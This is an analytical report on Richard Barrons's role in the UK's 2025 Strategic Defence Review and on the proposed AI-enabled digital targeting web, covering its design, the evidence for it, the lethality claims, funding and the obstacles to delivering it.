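# Richard Barrons on AI, digital targeting and software-defined forces in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

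## Richard Barrons and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired British Army officer, was one of the three people who led the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which the UK government published on 2 June 2025. He argues that Britain should build its forces around shared data and artificial intelligence (AI), with a network through which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. The SDR recommended such a network, called the "digital targeting web", and the government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations. Barrons calls the whole programme the biggest transformation of British defence for 150 years. Defence observers disagree about whether the Ministry of Defence (MOD) can build the network, how much fighting power it would add, and how much of the decision to attack should be left to people.

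### Career and commercial interests

Barrons joined the Army in 1977 as an artillery officer and served in Bosnia, Kosovo, Northern Ireland, Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2013 to 2016 he led Joint Forces Command, which ran the functions that the Army, Navy and Air Force share. According to the author's note to *Victors and Victims*, a paper he later wrote for LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, the command had 23,000 people, a budget of £4.3 billion and responsibility for intelligence, special forces, surveillance, communications and information systems. A targeting network would have to connect much of this.

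He is now co-chair of Universal Defence and Security Solutions, a consultancy. Since the review he has also co-chaired the defence and resilience group of TheCityUK, a trade association for the finance industry. In evidence for the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026), Barrons said that private companies develop the sensors, secure cloud computing and AI behind a modern targeting network, that military operators and technical experts should develop the network side by side, and that the new way of buying equipment will work only with private capital. A ministry that took this advice would send more work to technology firms and more business to investors. His posts are relevant to the advice because defence consultancies operate in this market and TheCityUK represents investors.

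None of this shows that a commercial interest shaped a recommendation. At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Strategic Defence Review* (2024), Lord Robertson, the lead reviewer, said that he and Barrons had stood back from any involvement that might compromise them, and that everyone on the review's teams and panels had to declare their interests. Barrons said at the same hearing that he had no career left and so "no axe to grind". That is a fair point about promotion and loyalty to a service, but it does not address business interests. It seems reasonable to give his word most weight on how commanders find and strike targets, which he knows from experience, and to look for other evidence when he says that industry can deliver quickly or that private money will help to pay.

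### How the review was made

Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the review in July 2024, within two weeks of the general election. It was the first defence review led by people from outside the MOD. Robertson had overseen the 1998 defence review as Defence Secretary and then served as Secretary-General of NATO. Fiona Hill is a foreign policy specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Barrons described himself as "the military voice".

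Six specialists worked under the three reviewers, covering technology, industry, NATO, procurement, personnel and the Treasury's concerns. A secretariat of about 20 included staff from other departments and officers from allied forces. The team consulted on 24 propositions about defence, and 1,700 individuals and organisations sent more than 8,000 responses. AI tools sorted them, but Robertson said the reviewers read everything the MOD submitted and a substantial number of the other responses. In October and November 2024, more than 150 experts on 27 panels tested the MOD's answers.

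Nine days after the review's publication, Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the team had produced a first draft on 20 December 2024 and handed over the final version on 10 March 2025 (*Strategic Defence Review*, 2025). One MP had read in the press that the published text was version 14. Barrons said there had been about five solid drafts, and that much of the revision improved the writing without changing the recommendations: "We were not seen off on anything that truly mattered to us."

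The planned funding changed during the review. Barrons later said that the original spending plan would have meant "a brilliant narrative and enormous cuts". In February 2025 the government promised to spend 2.5% of national income on defence from 2027, with an ambition of 3% in the next Parliament, and the reviewers fitted their programme to those figures.

### External, but not independent

At a hearing in July 2026, an MP described the reviewers as an independent team. "We were never independent," Barrons replied, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). He called them external, meaning that they came from outside the MOD but worked for the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. They had to answer the two questions those ministers set: what British defence needed to do, and what it could get for the money on offer.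 Their terms of reference did not allow them to argue for more money sooner. Robertson defended the arrangement, saying that an independent review would have been "just another think-tank report", although in December 2024 he had called the three of them "independent reviewers".

Keith Dear, one of the experts on the review's panels, thought the reviewers had the worst of both positions. In June 2025 the committee's chair read out his description of them as "neither independent and external, nor internal and owned by the MOD". Dear guessed that this had kept them from going as far as they wanted. Robertson dismissed such criticism as nit-picking. A year later, Barrons in effect conceded part of it by acknowledging that the limit on money was real. The objection looks weaker on data and AI, because Barrons says all the major ideas survived the drafting, though he is not a neutral witness.

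The review cannot be read as Barrons's work alone, because all three reviewers signed it. Barrons credited a drafting team with the first version, and other government departments commented on it before publication. He also told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the ideas belonged to the MOD and the armed forces as much as to the reviewers. The name of the central project was also a compromise. He prefers "digital kill web" and regrets that the reviewers "had to settle on the word 'targeting'".

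The UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) opens with an introduction by Starmer and a foreword by John Healey, then Defence Secretary. The ministers and the reviewers do not always claim the same thing. For example, Healey promises an Army ten times more lethal, while the reviewers write only that the Army is aiming for this. The reviewers' job ended when they delivered the report, and they did not help the MOD write the 2026 Defence Investment Plan, which assigns money to their recommendations.

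### What Barrons thought before the review

His own thinking is easier to see in what he said and wrote over the previous decade. On 3 December 2024, seventeen days before the first draft, he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that two themes were central to transforming armed forces. The first was a foundation of data, made up of AI-operated cloud computing, networks and "synthetic environments" (computer simulations for training, planning and testing). The forces plug their equipment into this foundation. The second was a gradual shift in the equipment itself, towards a mix of crewed machines, uncrewed machines steered remotely, and autonomous machines that do at least part of their task without being steered. Barrons expected autonomous machines to predominate in time, at a pace that would depend on progress in AI "and the trust in it".

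Robertson had told the same hearing that the reviewers had not yet begun making recommendations, but Barrons evidently already knew the direction they would take. Six months later the SDR described a common digital foundation of "data, Artificial Intelligence (AI), synthetic environments, and networks", almost the same as the list Barrons had given.

The match is evidence of his influence but not proof, because similar ideas had circulated in the MOD for years, partly thanks to him. In 2015, while still in command, he launched a proposition called "Warfare in the Information Age". He later told MPs that they would find echoes of it in the review, as the MOD had developed it since. The Atlantic Council's *SDSR* (2015) records that he discussed it at a private meeting in Washington that December. After leaving the Army, he returned to the theme in a talk at the Royal United Services Institute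 (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published as RUSI's *Warfare in the Information Age* (2016).

His later writing put more emphasis on combining technologies. In an October 2017 article, partly preserved as the Lifeboat Foundation's *The nature of warfare is changing. It's time governments caught up* (2017), he wrote that military success would go to those who "conceive, design, build and operate combinations of information-based technologies". He named caution, bureaucratic inertia and vested interests as the obstacles. The LSE paper, subtitled *Creating a Military for the Digital Age*, contains eight principles for such a force and a warning that Britain must rethink its military capabilities from the ground up. He was more guarded in public about autonomy. Shortly after 116 technology experts asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons in 2017, he told The Independent that Britain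 would always keep a person involved in operating its weapons, though other countries might not.

In an article for the Global Strategy Forum, Barrons (2020) named specific fields in which Britain was not leading, including AI-enabled command and control, space-based surveillance and advanced autonomous platforms. He signed it as co-chairman of his consultancy, and he also argued that British defence firms would need more than "a trickle of business" from updating a shrinking stock of conventional equipment. His analysis plainly matched his commercial interest. In his favour, he was already pressing for forces fit for the information age in 2015, when he was a serving officer with no consultancy to promote.

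### The diagnosis

The reviewers argue for change first because Britain's likely opponent has changed. For three decades after the Cold War, British forces mostly fought non-state groups a long way from home. Over that period full-time personnel fell from more than 311,000 to about 136,000, and defence spending fell from 4.1% of national income in 1989 to 2.3%. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought back the possibility of war with a state that has advanced forces. The reviewers expect that such a war would be long, intense and costly, and that Britain would fight it alongside its NATO allies. In the SDR they judge the forces unready for it, with inadequate ammunition stocks, medical services that could not cope with mass casualties, and systems for carrying data that lack scale and resilience and run an "intolerable" risk of cyber-attack.

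The war in Ukraine also showed that cheap weapons, many built from commercial parts, can damage or exhaust expensive ones. Innovation now often happens in days or weeks, whereas the MOD takes six and a half years on average to award a contract worth more than £20 million. Healey writes in his foreword that drones now kill more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery does. Barrons, however, told MPs in June 2025 that NATO would not fight the way Ukraine has to, and that counter-drone technology was about to "reset the balance". A year later he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that it would be "absolutely wrong" to model British forces on what happened in Ukraine or in the 2026 war in Iran.

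The reviewers therefore conclude that counting people and platforms (the ships, aircraft and vehicles that carry sensors and weapons) is an "outdated and inadequate" way to measure military power. Later they say, more mildly, that numbers are "not solely" the measure, and that power also depends on how fast the forces and industry bring new technology into use and how effectively they use networked equipment. The milder version is easier to defend and fits the recommendations better. The reviewers rule out any cut in full-time personnel, want a small increase in the Army, and ask for 20% more active reserves when there is money for them. Barrons himself says that a kill web without ammunition "does not work".

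The new measure, lethality, is harder to apply than a tank count. Counting tanks is crude, but anyone can do it and compare the result with last year's. The reviewers ask the MOD to establish a metric for lethality, which suggests that it did not have a satisfactory one at the time.

### Three terms

A footnote to the SDR defines lethality as the combat power of the armed forces, including both "disruptive and destructive force". Jamming an enemy's radios or disabling an air-defence computer therefore counts, even if nobody dies. When an MP asked Barrons what the word meant, he gave a narrower definition. He described an infantry company of about 100 soldiers and asked how much of the enemy it could destroy in a fixed time, given how far it can see and how much fire it can call on. His definition is easier to picture and perhaps to test, but it leaves out most of the disruption covered by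 the SDR's.

The Integrated Force is a new way of organising the services, in which the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, designs and directs all the non-nuclear forces as one, and the separate services deliver their parts of that design. At present the Army, Navy and Air Force largely plan, equip and train separately, and the reviewers complain that they form a force that "joins up only on the battlefield". If a warship's radar picks up a missile launcher that an Army battery could hit, but the two services bought systems that cannot exchange data, the crews have to improvise a link in the middle of a war. The reviewers set no final form for the Integrated Force and expect its design to keep changing as threats and technology do.

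A software-defined force depends for its fighting power mainly on data, networks and software that it can update quickly across many platforms. The SDR mentions "software-defined warfare" in passing, as the reason why the Integrated Force needs shared data and a common digital foundation. The performance of more conventional equipment is largely settled when it leaves the factory, so improving it means years of refitting or buying a replacement. If a thousand drones run the same program for recognising vehicles, a better version can improve all of them, possibly overnight. A bad version, or an enemy who gets into the program, would also affect all of them.

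One service could work in this way by itself, and one commander could direct all three services even if their computers were incompatible. The reviewers want both changes together because a software update can reach the whole force only if somebody has the authority to make every service use common standards.

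## Barrons' case for a force connected by data and AI

The UK Government's Strategic Defence Review says that data and digital systems underpin every modern military capability, so the MOD can no longer weigh them against missiles, ships or tanks as one option among several. It recommends that the ministry protect digital spending as a "no-fail priority" and, each year, move at least 10% of its spending on shared digital platforms and services from current technology to the next generation.

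The reasoning is that data and weapons work together. A missile that flies 500 kilometres is of little use to a crew that can see only 30, and better information about the enemy makes every missile in store more valuable. The money also needs protection for a bureaucratic reason, which is that a network everybody shares has no obvious group to argue for it, as the Navy would for a new frigate. The reviewers list the loss of central funding among the causes of the MOD's slow digital progress, along with inconsistent technical standards and a lasting shortage of digital skills.

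The claim goes too far if taken literally. Money spent on cloud computing cannot also buy shells, and in the same chapter the Chief of the Defence Staff is asked to balance spending on front-line forces against spending on what sustains them. The claim works better as a budgeting rule to fund the digital foundation before debating what to connect to it.

### The layers of the web

The reviewers chose the digital targeting web as the project that would force the MOD to build this foundation. They think one clear mission, with digital leaders accountable for it, could succeed where earlier efforts failed.

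The first layer consists of sensors. Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee in July 2026 that these include anything that helps commanders understand their surroundings, from satellites, aircraft, drones, ships and vehicles to mobile phones and databases. Radio, cable and satellite networks carry what the sensors collect. An enemy will try to jam or hack these links, and the reviewers expect the first attacks of a war to target them.

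The data then has to be made comparable. A ship's radar gives a distance and a bearing from a moving ship, a satellite gives a picture, and an intelligence report may give only the name of a village. A data fabric joins information held in different places and formats so that people can use it together. Much of that information is secret, so the web also needs the Secret Cloud, a planned platform where all of defence could store and share material classified as Secret. It would not hold everything, because the reviewers want some command systems for space to work at higher classifications. The web would also depend on the Digital Backbone, which POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes as a separate MOD programme to bring together 11 sets of digital services.

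In Barrons' account, AI helps to build a picture of events from the combined data, ranks the possible targets and allocates them to weapons. The results go to the "deciders". In describing the web, the reviewers do not specify that a decider must be a person, but POST puts people in that role and calls the web a decision support system for human operators. Effectors then carry out the decision. They include missiles, guns, armed drones and cyber operations that shut down an enemy system.

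Ministers call this an ecosystem because no company could sell all of it to the MOD as a finished product. POST describes a series of interconnected systems from several industrial partners, with the services' own projects feeding into them. The Army has Asgard, a digital system for finding and attacking targets at longer range. The Navy has the Maritime Fighting Web, and the RAF has NEXUS, which passes information directly between aircraft and units on the ground.

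Barrons wants the MOD to begin by "gluing things together". It already has sensors, weapons, data centres and early AI tools, and it can buy services from firms such as Palantir, an American data company. When an MP asked whether the Defence Investment Plan set out how money would be split between sensors, weapons, data and AI, Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee that it did not. He said this was probably a good thing, because if the MOD were sure of the answer now, it would be wrong. That is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it makes the targeting web hard to scrutinise, because almost any purchase can count as part of it and Parliament has no fixed specification to check it against.

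### Standards from the centre, applications from the front line

The reviewers propose that the MOD's Chief Information Officer define the digital targeting web's core platform and technical standards, from the hardware ports on drones to the protocols that communications and AI systems use. Front-line personnel would build the applications they need on that platform, and headquarters would use what they learned to improve the design. Smartphones work in much the same way, with one company controlling the operating system and thousands of others writing apps.

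This division of responsibility suits what each side knows, because the centre can see what has to be the same everywhere and units in the field can see which tools they lack. A drone unit might write a program that spots changes in enemy jamming. If the program follows the common standards, a ship's crew could soon run it too.

A service that has already paid for an incompatible system has good reason to ask for an exemption, and the Chief Information Officer would have to refuse. The SDR proposes a data and AI lead for each portfolio of equipment purchases, who would raise compatibility problems before the MOD signs a contract. The reviewers also want the MOD to retire old systems, partly because of their cyber risk.

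### Following one target

In the reviewers' example of the web, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a target, and an F-35 fighter, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. They give only this outline, but the target could be a mobile radar that guides enemy air-defence missiles.

A satellite picks up the radar's signal and gives a rough position. A British warship offshore detects the same signal and takes a bearing on it. Both reports travel over the network to the secure cloud, where the data fabric converts them to the same coordinates and time. AI software finds that they probably describe the same radar, then looks up its type and the range of its missiles in stored records. British aircraft are due to pass within that range in an hour, so the software ranks the radar above a nearby fuel truck. If the position is still too vague, the software can point out a reconnaissance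 drone close enough to check, as in one of POST's hypothetical cases.

The software then compares the available effectors:

- An F-35 could arrive quickly, but its pilot might have to fly within reach of the missiles.
- An armed drone is cheaper and has nobody on board, though it is slower and the enemy may shoot it down.
- A cyber operation could blind the radar without an explosion, but only if specialists have already found a way into its computers, and the effect may not last.

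A commander might choose the cyber operation to silence the radar for only an hour, or send the drone to destroy it and keep the F-35 in reserve. The order goes out over the same network, and the sensors show whether the signal has stopped.

In a chain confined to one service, the ship's crew report to a naval headquarters, which can offer a naval weapon if one is in range. If not, the staff contact an air headquarters, where officers enter the position into their own system, check it and look for an aircraft. The satellite's report may be in an intelligence system that neither headquarters can read, and the cyber specialists may never hear about the target. Real forces reduce these gaps with liaison officers and improvised links, so the contrast is usually less stark.

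The web saves time by shortening the handovers between staffs. To take an invented example, suppose the staffs need 40 minutes to pass on and check the reports, and the aircraft needs 15 minutes to arrive. The attack takes 55 minutes, and a radar crew that moves every half-hour has gone. If the web cuts the staff work to 5 minutes, the attack takes 20 minutes and reaches the radar before it moves. Faster computing would then add little, because cutting the 5 minutes to 1 would save only another 4.

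The wider choice may matter more in a long war. Barrons told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that forces will combine specialised missiles, which are expensive and slow to make, with large numbers of much cheaper weapons. The cheaper weapons save money only if someone can match each one to a suitable target. A commander who can see only one service's weapons may have to use an expensive missile on a target that another service's drone could have destroyed.

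Combining sensors also helps with targets that no single sensor can find reliably. Atlantic Bastion, the Navy's plan to guard the North Atlantic against Russian submarines, would link frigates, uncrewed vessels and other sensors above and below the water. According to the SDR, AI would power the acoustic detection systems, which would connect to the targeting web.

### More than targeting

Barrons objects to the word "targeting" because it implies the web does nothing else. He described the web to the House of Commons Defence Committee as the architecture of command and control, the arrangements through which commanders learn what is happening, make decisions and direct their forces. In his account, it covers how forces manoeuvre, support one another, coordinate and train, as well as what they shoot at. He called it "the key architecture of defence" for war in this century in Forces News'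 *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*, a 2026 progress report.

Another of POST's hypothetical cases illustrates what he means. A Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones heading for a British base on an island. It destroys some, but others get past. People at a headquarters confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest, which is targeting in the ordinary sense. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their air defences. They would want that warning even if no jet were available. Similarly, a pilot could use data on the reach of an enemy radar to decide which route to avoid, a supply convoy could use it to decide where to stop, and instructors could later replay it in a simulator.

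His own term, "kill web", hardly solves the problem, since killing is an even narrower activity than targeting. But he is right about the substance, which makes the web's reliability more important. If the web only helped to select targets, the forces would lose some chances to strike when it broke down, but if it carries all command and control, a cyber-attack or a faulty update could also disrupt movement and supply.

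Barrons acknowledges this danger. Cloud services run on computers in buildings that missiles can hit, and he told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that none of the 64 data centres on MOD land is underground. He also pointed to Iran's attack on Amazon's cloud business in the United Arab Emirates.

### Why the web needs AI

Barrons argues that a network of every available sensor produces more data than people can process in time. "Without AI, you cannot manage it," he told the House of Commons Defence Committee. The number of possible decisions also grows quickly. With 200 targets and 50 weapons there are 10,000 possible pairings, and no staff could reassess them all every minute as targets move and aircraft burn fuel.

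This is a convincing argument for automating the sorting and matching, but not every step needs advanced AI. Conventional software can already assign weapons to targets once somebody has described both accurately. AI is probably most valuable earlier, when the system has to recognise a vehicle in an image or extract a location from a written report. The volume of data does not justify letting a machine make the final decision, and Barrons speaks of AI "supervised by clever people".

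His wording is still stronger than that of the review he signed. In the SDR, AI informs the web, whereas Barrons says that AI manages the web's data. On the day the government published the review, a defence official also told Janes, a defence news publisher, that AI would manage a secure, cloud-based data system linking sensors in space, in the air, on the surface and below it to a full range of effectors.

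Barrons' main evidence that such a network works is the American air campaign over Iran in 2026, in which he says the United States hit a thousand targets a day. The campaign suggests that a military can run a network of this kind on a very large scale, but it is much weaker evidence of what Britain would gain. The United States has far more aircraft, satellites and munitions, and the number of targets hit doesn't show how much these contributed and how much the network did. Barrons has also warned against modelling British forces on that war. His warning is consistent with his case for the network if he means that Britain should copy the network but not the mix of weapons, although that mix limits how much any network can do.

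### Sharing with allies and deciding alone

Barrons wants the web to connect with NATO allies' systems from the start. He calls it "an instrument of interoperability", meaning it should help different countries' forces work together. The reviewers want Britain to influence NATO's technical standards and adopt them by default. A Norwegian drone could then destroy the enemy radar that an American satellite had found.

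He also wants Britain to be able to make some decisions without its allies watching. He told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that most exchanges between sensors are routine and can use technology that allies share. For sensitive decisions, Britain could run the same AI tools behind a firewall or develop its own, which might be worse but still good enough.

A firewall can stop an ally from reading British plans, but a foreign supplier could still stop providing updates and support. POST warns that dependence on international technology companies can undermine national autonomy. Barrons' own test is that Britain must be able to command its forces without any ally's cooperation. A web that relied on an American company's software might not pass that test, even if the servers were in Britain.

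### Digital warfighters

The reviewers propose a Digital Warfighter group to help existing units operate these systems. Its members would deploy beside conventional troops and work with sensors, drones and AI. Under the SDR, they would analyse battlefield data as it arrives, predict threats, improve plans, speed up decisions and help units in different domains communicate. In the radar example, they might notice that the software had mistaken a decoy for the real radar and correct the error before the next attack.

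The group would combine regular personnel, reservists, civilians and people from industry. To attract recruits who would not normally consider a defence career, the reviewers want it to offer flexible working and be exempt from some of the usual rules on recruitment and pay. The pay exemptions are presumably needed because technology companies compete for the same people. The MOD would also plan the workforce of its new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command as part of the group. The reviewers expect civilians and reservists to fill most of that command's posts because there is more expertise outside the forces.

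Barrons values close contact between specialists and troops because software has to change during a war. In Ukraine, he says, front-line users sometimes get help from industry within hours. A programmer who works beside a drone crew can see a fault directly instead of waiting for a written report. But company employees, unlike soldiers, can usually resign when the work becomes too dangerous, so commanders would need enough uniformed specialists to keep the web running if the civilians left.

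### The AI fund and artificial general intelligence

To get AI into use faster, the reviewers recommend a Defence AI Investment Fund, a protected budget for adopting AI across defence that would prioritise the most promising uses. The budget needs protection because new technology is easy to cut when a ship or aircraft programme overspends. The SDR's recommendation does not include a sum or explain how the MOD should judge which uses are promising. The reviewers expect the wider shift to AI and autonomy to make the forces more accurate and lethal, and to make equipment cheaper.

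They also give a longer-term reason for investing in data, writing that digital systems are integral to "preparing the ground" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A footnote defines this as AI that matches or surpasses people's ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations unaided. In the chapter on the Integrated Force, they call AGI's potential impact profound but do not explain what the preparation would involve. Good data and ample computing power would help the forces use such a system but would not by themselves help anyone control it.

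Barrons was more explicit in July 2026, telling the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that AI had reached roughly the stage of the canvas-and-string aeroplanes of 1914, when nobody could foresee the F-35. He expects AI to outgrow people's ability to keep up with it "quite quickly", and possibly their ability to control it. If he is right, the web's ability to connect any sensor to any weapon, which makes it attractive, would also make losing control of its software more dangerous.

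## Whether the targeting web can be built and make British forces far more lethal

The programme's most ambitious numerical goal is to make the Army ten times more lethal. The UK Government's Strategic Defence Review ties this goal to "Recce-Strike", the Army's plan to find and hit an enemy from further away by combining armoured vehicles with drones, long-range weapons and software. The tenfold increase is relative to a conventional armoured brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers built around tanks. Janes quotes the review's advice that the Army should be "bolder in its ambition, seeking to increase lethality 10-fold". Healey's firmer promise in the foreword covers the whole Army and does not mention a brigade.

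Making part of an army ten times as lethal raises the whole army's lethality by less than tenfold. If an army has six equal brigades and rebuilds two of them to be ten times as lethal, its total lethality rises from 6 units to 24, a fourfold increase. It would have to rebuild all six to achieve a tenfold increase. Barrons told Forces News in May 2026 that the Army understood the new way of fighting but had money for roughly the first 20% of it, and needed perhaps another £500 million a year to move faster.

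RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* questions what a tenfold increase means and how it fits with the Army chief's existing aim of doubling combat power by 2027 and doubling it again by 2030. That aim would quadruple combat power, so the Army would still have to multiply it by two and a half to reach a tenfold increase.

A year after the reviewers asked for a way to measure lethality, ministers repeated the promise of a tenfold increase in the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) and backed it with more than £20 billion. The chapters on the Army and the targeting web give no date for reaching the target and no metric, though the MOD may have one that it did not use there. The £20 billion also pays for armoured vehicles and long-range missiles, so even a measured tenfold gain would not show how much the web contributed.

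### Evidence from trials and wars

The British evidence comes mostly from Project ASGARD, the Army's own targeting system, on which the MOD spent £100 million over two years and plans to spend another £370 million over the next four. Soldiers used a prototype in May 2025 at an exercise in Estonia, where more than 2,500 British personnel with 300 vehicles trained alongside NATO allies for over four weeks. British troops stationed there now use the system. The UK government says ASGARD has cut the time they take to detect a target, decide and strike, but the investment plan gives no before-and-after times, no count of targets found or missed, and no comparison with a unit that fought without the system. The exercise is decent evidence that soldiers can use ASGARD, but there is little evidence of how many more targets they would hit with it in a war.

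There is even less evidence from the other trials. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026), a Janes article, reports that the MOD tested a first version of the web in Norway with the Commando Force, the Royal Marines' fighting formation, and that hundreds of soldiers used it as part of ASGARD at Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026. The article gives no results from either trial.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, described some NATO experiments that at least included a comparison. In evidence for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *SDR implementation* (2026), he said that attack helicopters flying with drones did much better in their missions than helicopters or drones alone. He gave no figures, and a helicopter with its own drones is far more limited than a network across all the services.

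Ukraine's DELTA, a combat system with a module for planning and directing fire, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to a figure that POST repeats from the country's ministry for digital technology. This is the best evidence that a European country can run such a system in a long war against Russia. However, "up to" suggests a peak rather than an average, and the ministry has an interest in DELTA looking good. The figure also doesn't show how many strikes would have succeeded without DELTA, or whether a typical success destroyed a tank or wounded one soldier.

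Barrons' example of the American campaign over Iran has a similar weakness, because a force can hit a thousand targets a day without winning. After the war began, British aircraft shot down drones launched by Iran and its proxies, and Britain helped lead a multinational mission for the Strait of Hormuz. The strikes may well have reduced those threats, but they did not remove them.

### A bottleneck calculation

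Since nobody has published a measured comparison, simple arithmetic is a useful guide to how large the gain could be. Suppose that each day a force can find 100 targets, make 20 decisions to attack and fire 60 weapons. It uses one weapon per target, and half of them hit. It can only attack a target that it has found, decided on and has a weapon for, so:

hits per day = hit rate × the smallest of (targets found, decisions possible, weapons available)

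The smallest number is the 20 decisions, which gives 10 hits. If a targeting web increases decision capacity tenfold to 200, the weapons run out at 60 and the force gets 30 hits, three times as many as before.

| Case | Targets found | Decisions possible | Weapons available | Hit rate | Hits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 10 |
| Ten times the decisions | 100 | 200 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
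| Ten times the decisions, better accuracy | 100 | 200 | 60 | 75% | 45 |
| Ten times the decisions, perfect accuracy | 100 | 200 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Ten times the decisions, more sensors and weapons | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 100 |

Three times as many hits would still be a large improvement, and the web might add more by giving better data to the people aiming the weapons. But with 60 weapons a day, even perfect accuracy gives only 60 hits. To get 100 hits at the original accuracy, the force needs to find twice as many targets and have more than three times as many weapons.

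Stocks are a further limit. If the force has 1,800 weapons in store and no resupply, it can fire 20 a day for 90 days or 60 a day for 30 days. If half of them hit, it gets 900 hits either way, unless the web also improves accuracy. Getting those hits in the first month might decide the war, and a commander who can see more targets can choose more valuable ones. But if the war goes on, a force firing 60 a day runs out two months sooner.

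This is why Barrons said that a kill web without ammunition does not work. He told the House of Commons Defence Committee in July 2026 that the services want enough munitions for 30 days, and that the investment plan provides substantially less money than this would take. The plan does give £11.1 billion to weapons and munitions over four years and £7.5 billion to the web and its supporting infrastructure. Still, by Barrons' own account, the web cannot produce a tenfold gain by itself.

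### An old idea

The MOD tried something similar in the early 2000s with Network Enabled Capability, an effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons through shared networks. More than two decades later, RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* describes fast targeting across the services as only "seemingly within reach".

The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* traces the web back to the "revolution in military affairs", a 1990s theory that advanced technology would transform warfare. The American admiral William Owens, one of its best-known supporters, proposed a "system of systems" combining intelligence, command and control, and precision force. These correspond closely to the web's sensors, deciders and effectors. By 2000 Owens was complaining that the US military had "failed to realise the true promise" of the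 revolution. Elcano still considers the web a positive way forward, and suggests Britain might succeed by treating the change as a gradual evolution.

This history gives more reason to doubt the timetable than the idea. Armed forces in the 1990s did not have cheap drones, commercial cloud computing or software that could reliably recognise a vehicle in a picture. Ukraine has all of these and seems to have built a working system with them.

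In June 2026 Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, asked Knighton whether the Integrated Force was the latest "alchemy" by which governments hoped to get away with spending less. He said that Defence Digital, the MOD's technology organisation, appeared to have spent huge amounts of money "not getting very far" with the digital infrastructure, and he doubted that Britain could permanently keep a technological lead over an enemy who would adapt. Houghton has declared interests connected with technology suppliers including Thales and Secure Cloud+, so he has no obvious commercial reason to criticise the programme.

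Knighton told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that nobody intended the model to save money, and that delivering the whole review would require defence spending of 3.5% of national income. He argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine went badly partly because Russia could not combine its air and land forces. That is a good reason to integrate forces, but weak evidence of how much more lethal Britain's would become, since they presumably start from a better position than Russia's did.

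### Whether the web is difficult to build

Barrons told MPs in July 2026 that he would have moved faster on the targeting web "because I do not think that it is really difficult". He said companies have already invented most of the technology, so the MOD mainly has to apply it. He saw the main obstacle as the money arriving too late.

RUSI agreed in 2025 that most of the necessary technology already existed, much of it inside the MOD. The disagreement is about the other obstacles, including divided authority. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for what the web achieves, the National Armaments Director's group for the technical work, and each service for its own targeting systems. The command can coordinate the others but has little power to compel them, so it may have to negotiate if the Army and Navy choose software that cannot exchange data. The MOD also does not fully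 know what digital systems it owns, which makes "gluing things together" harder than Barrons implies.

Some of RUSI's criticisms support Barrons. The teams building the web were to have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year the web is due. Companies would have to work through existing contracts or invest their own time and hope to be paid later. Large defence firms can afford to do that, but small software companies usually can't.

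RUSI also objected to the lack of measurable outcomes. Officials told companies only that the objective was to increase targeting "scale, pace and precision by 2030", which almost any improvement would satisfy.

RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, is more favourable. Noah Sylvia, who wrote it, also co-wrote the 2025 article, so the two papers are better read as one specialist updating his view than as independent assessments. He found that the web had progressed significantly and had strong foundations, but he still recommended giving its leaders more authority and resources, publishing its technical architecture and standards, fixing skills shortages, giving industry clearer funding signals and testing the web at a realistic scale. The government had assigned money to the web four months earlier, so late funding was probably not the only obstacle, although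 the money had had little time to take effect.

Sylvia also lists command and control among the "related capabilities" that the MOD must integrate with the targeting web. Barrons sees the web as the architecture of command and control itself, so the MOD may be building something narrower than he has in mind.

Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) offers another explanation for the slow progress. It says the MOD gave digital projects low priority so that it could keep paying for older equipment programmes, and that Britain had "raided the future to pay for the past". If so, extra money for the web will not stay there unless somebody has the authority to stop other programmes from taking it. Barrons is probably right that connecting the first few systems is easy, but making every service keep its systems compatible for years is much harder, especially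 when budgets are tight.

### What the money covers

The published figures for the web range from about £1 billion to £17 billion, mainly because they cover different things.

| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than £1bn | Not specified | Healey's pledge for the web in the SDR |
| £1.8bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The targeting web |
| £5.5bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The Digital Backbone, the shared infrastructure beneath the web |
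| £7.5bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The web and backbone together |
| £740m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Selected web projects, including the Secret Cloud and image analysis |
| £420m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Selected improvements to the backbone |
| At least £17bn | 2030 to 2035 | The web and backbone together |

The two smallest amounts are part of the £7.5 billion. A written answer to an MP, the Ministry of Defence's *Military Intelligence* (2026), includes the £420 million in the £5.5 billion for the backbone and says it will pay for four measures to make the backbone more resilient, mainly against cyber threats. The £740 million is presumably part of the £1.8 billion, although the answer does not cover it. Rozouvan calls the £1.8 billion "additional", but the plan does not, and it describes the money in almost the same words that Healey used for his original pledge. Adding the £1.8 billion to that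 pledge would probably count some of the money twice.

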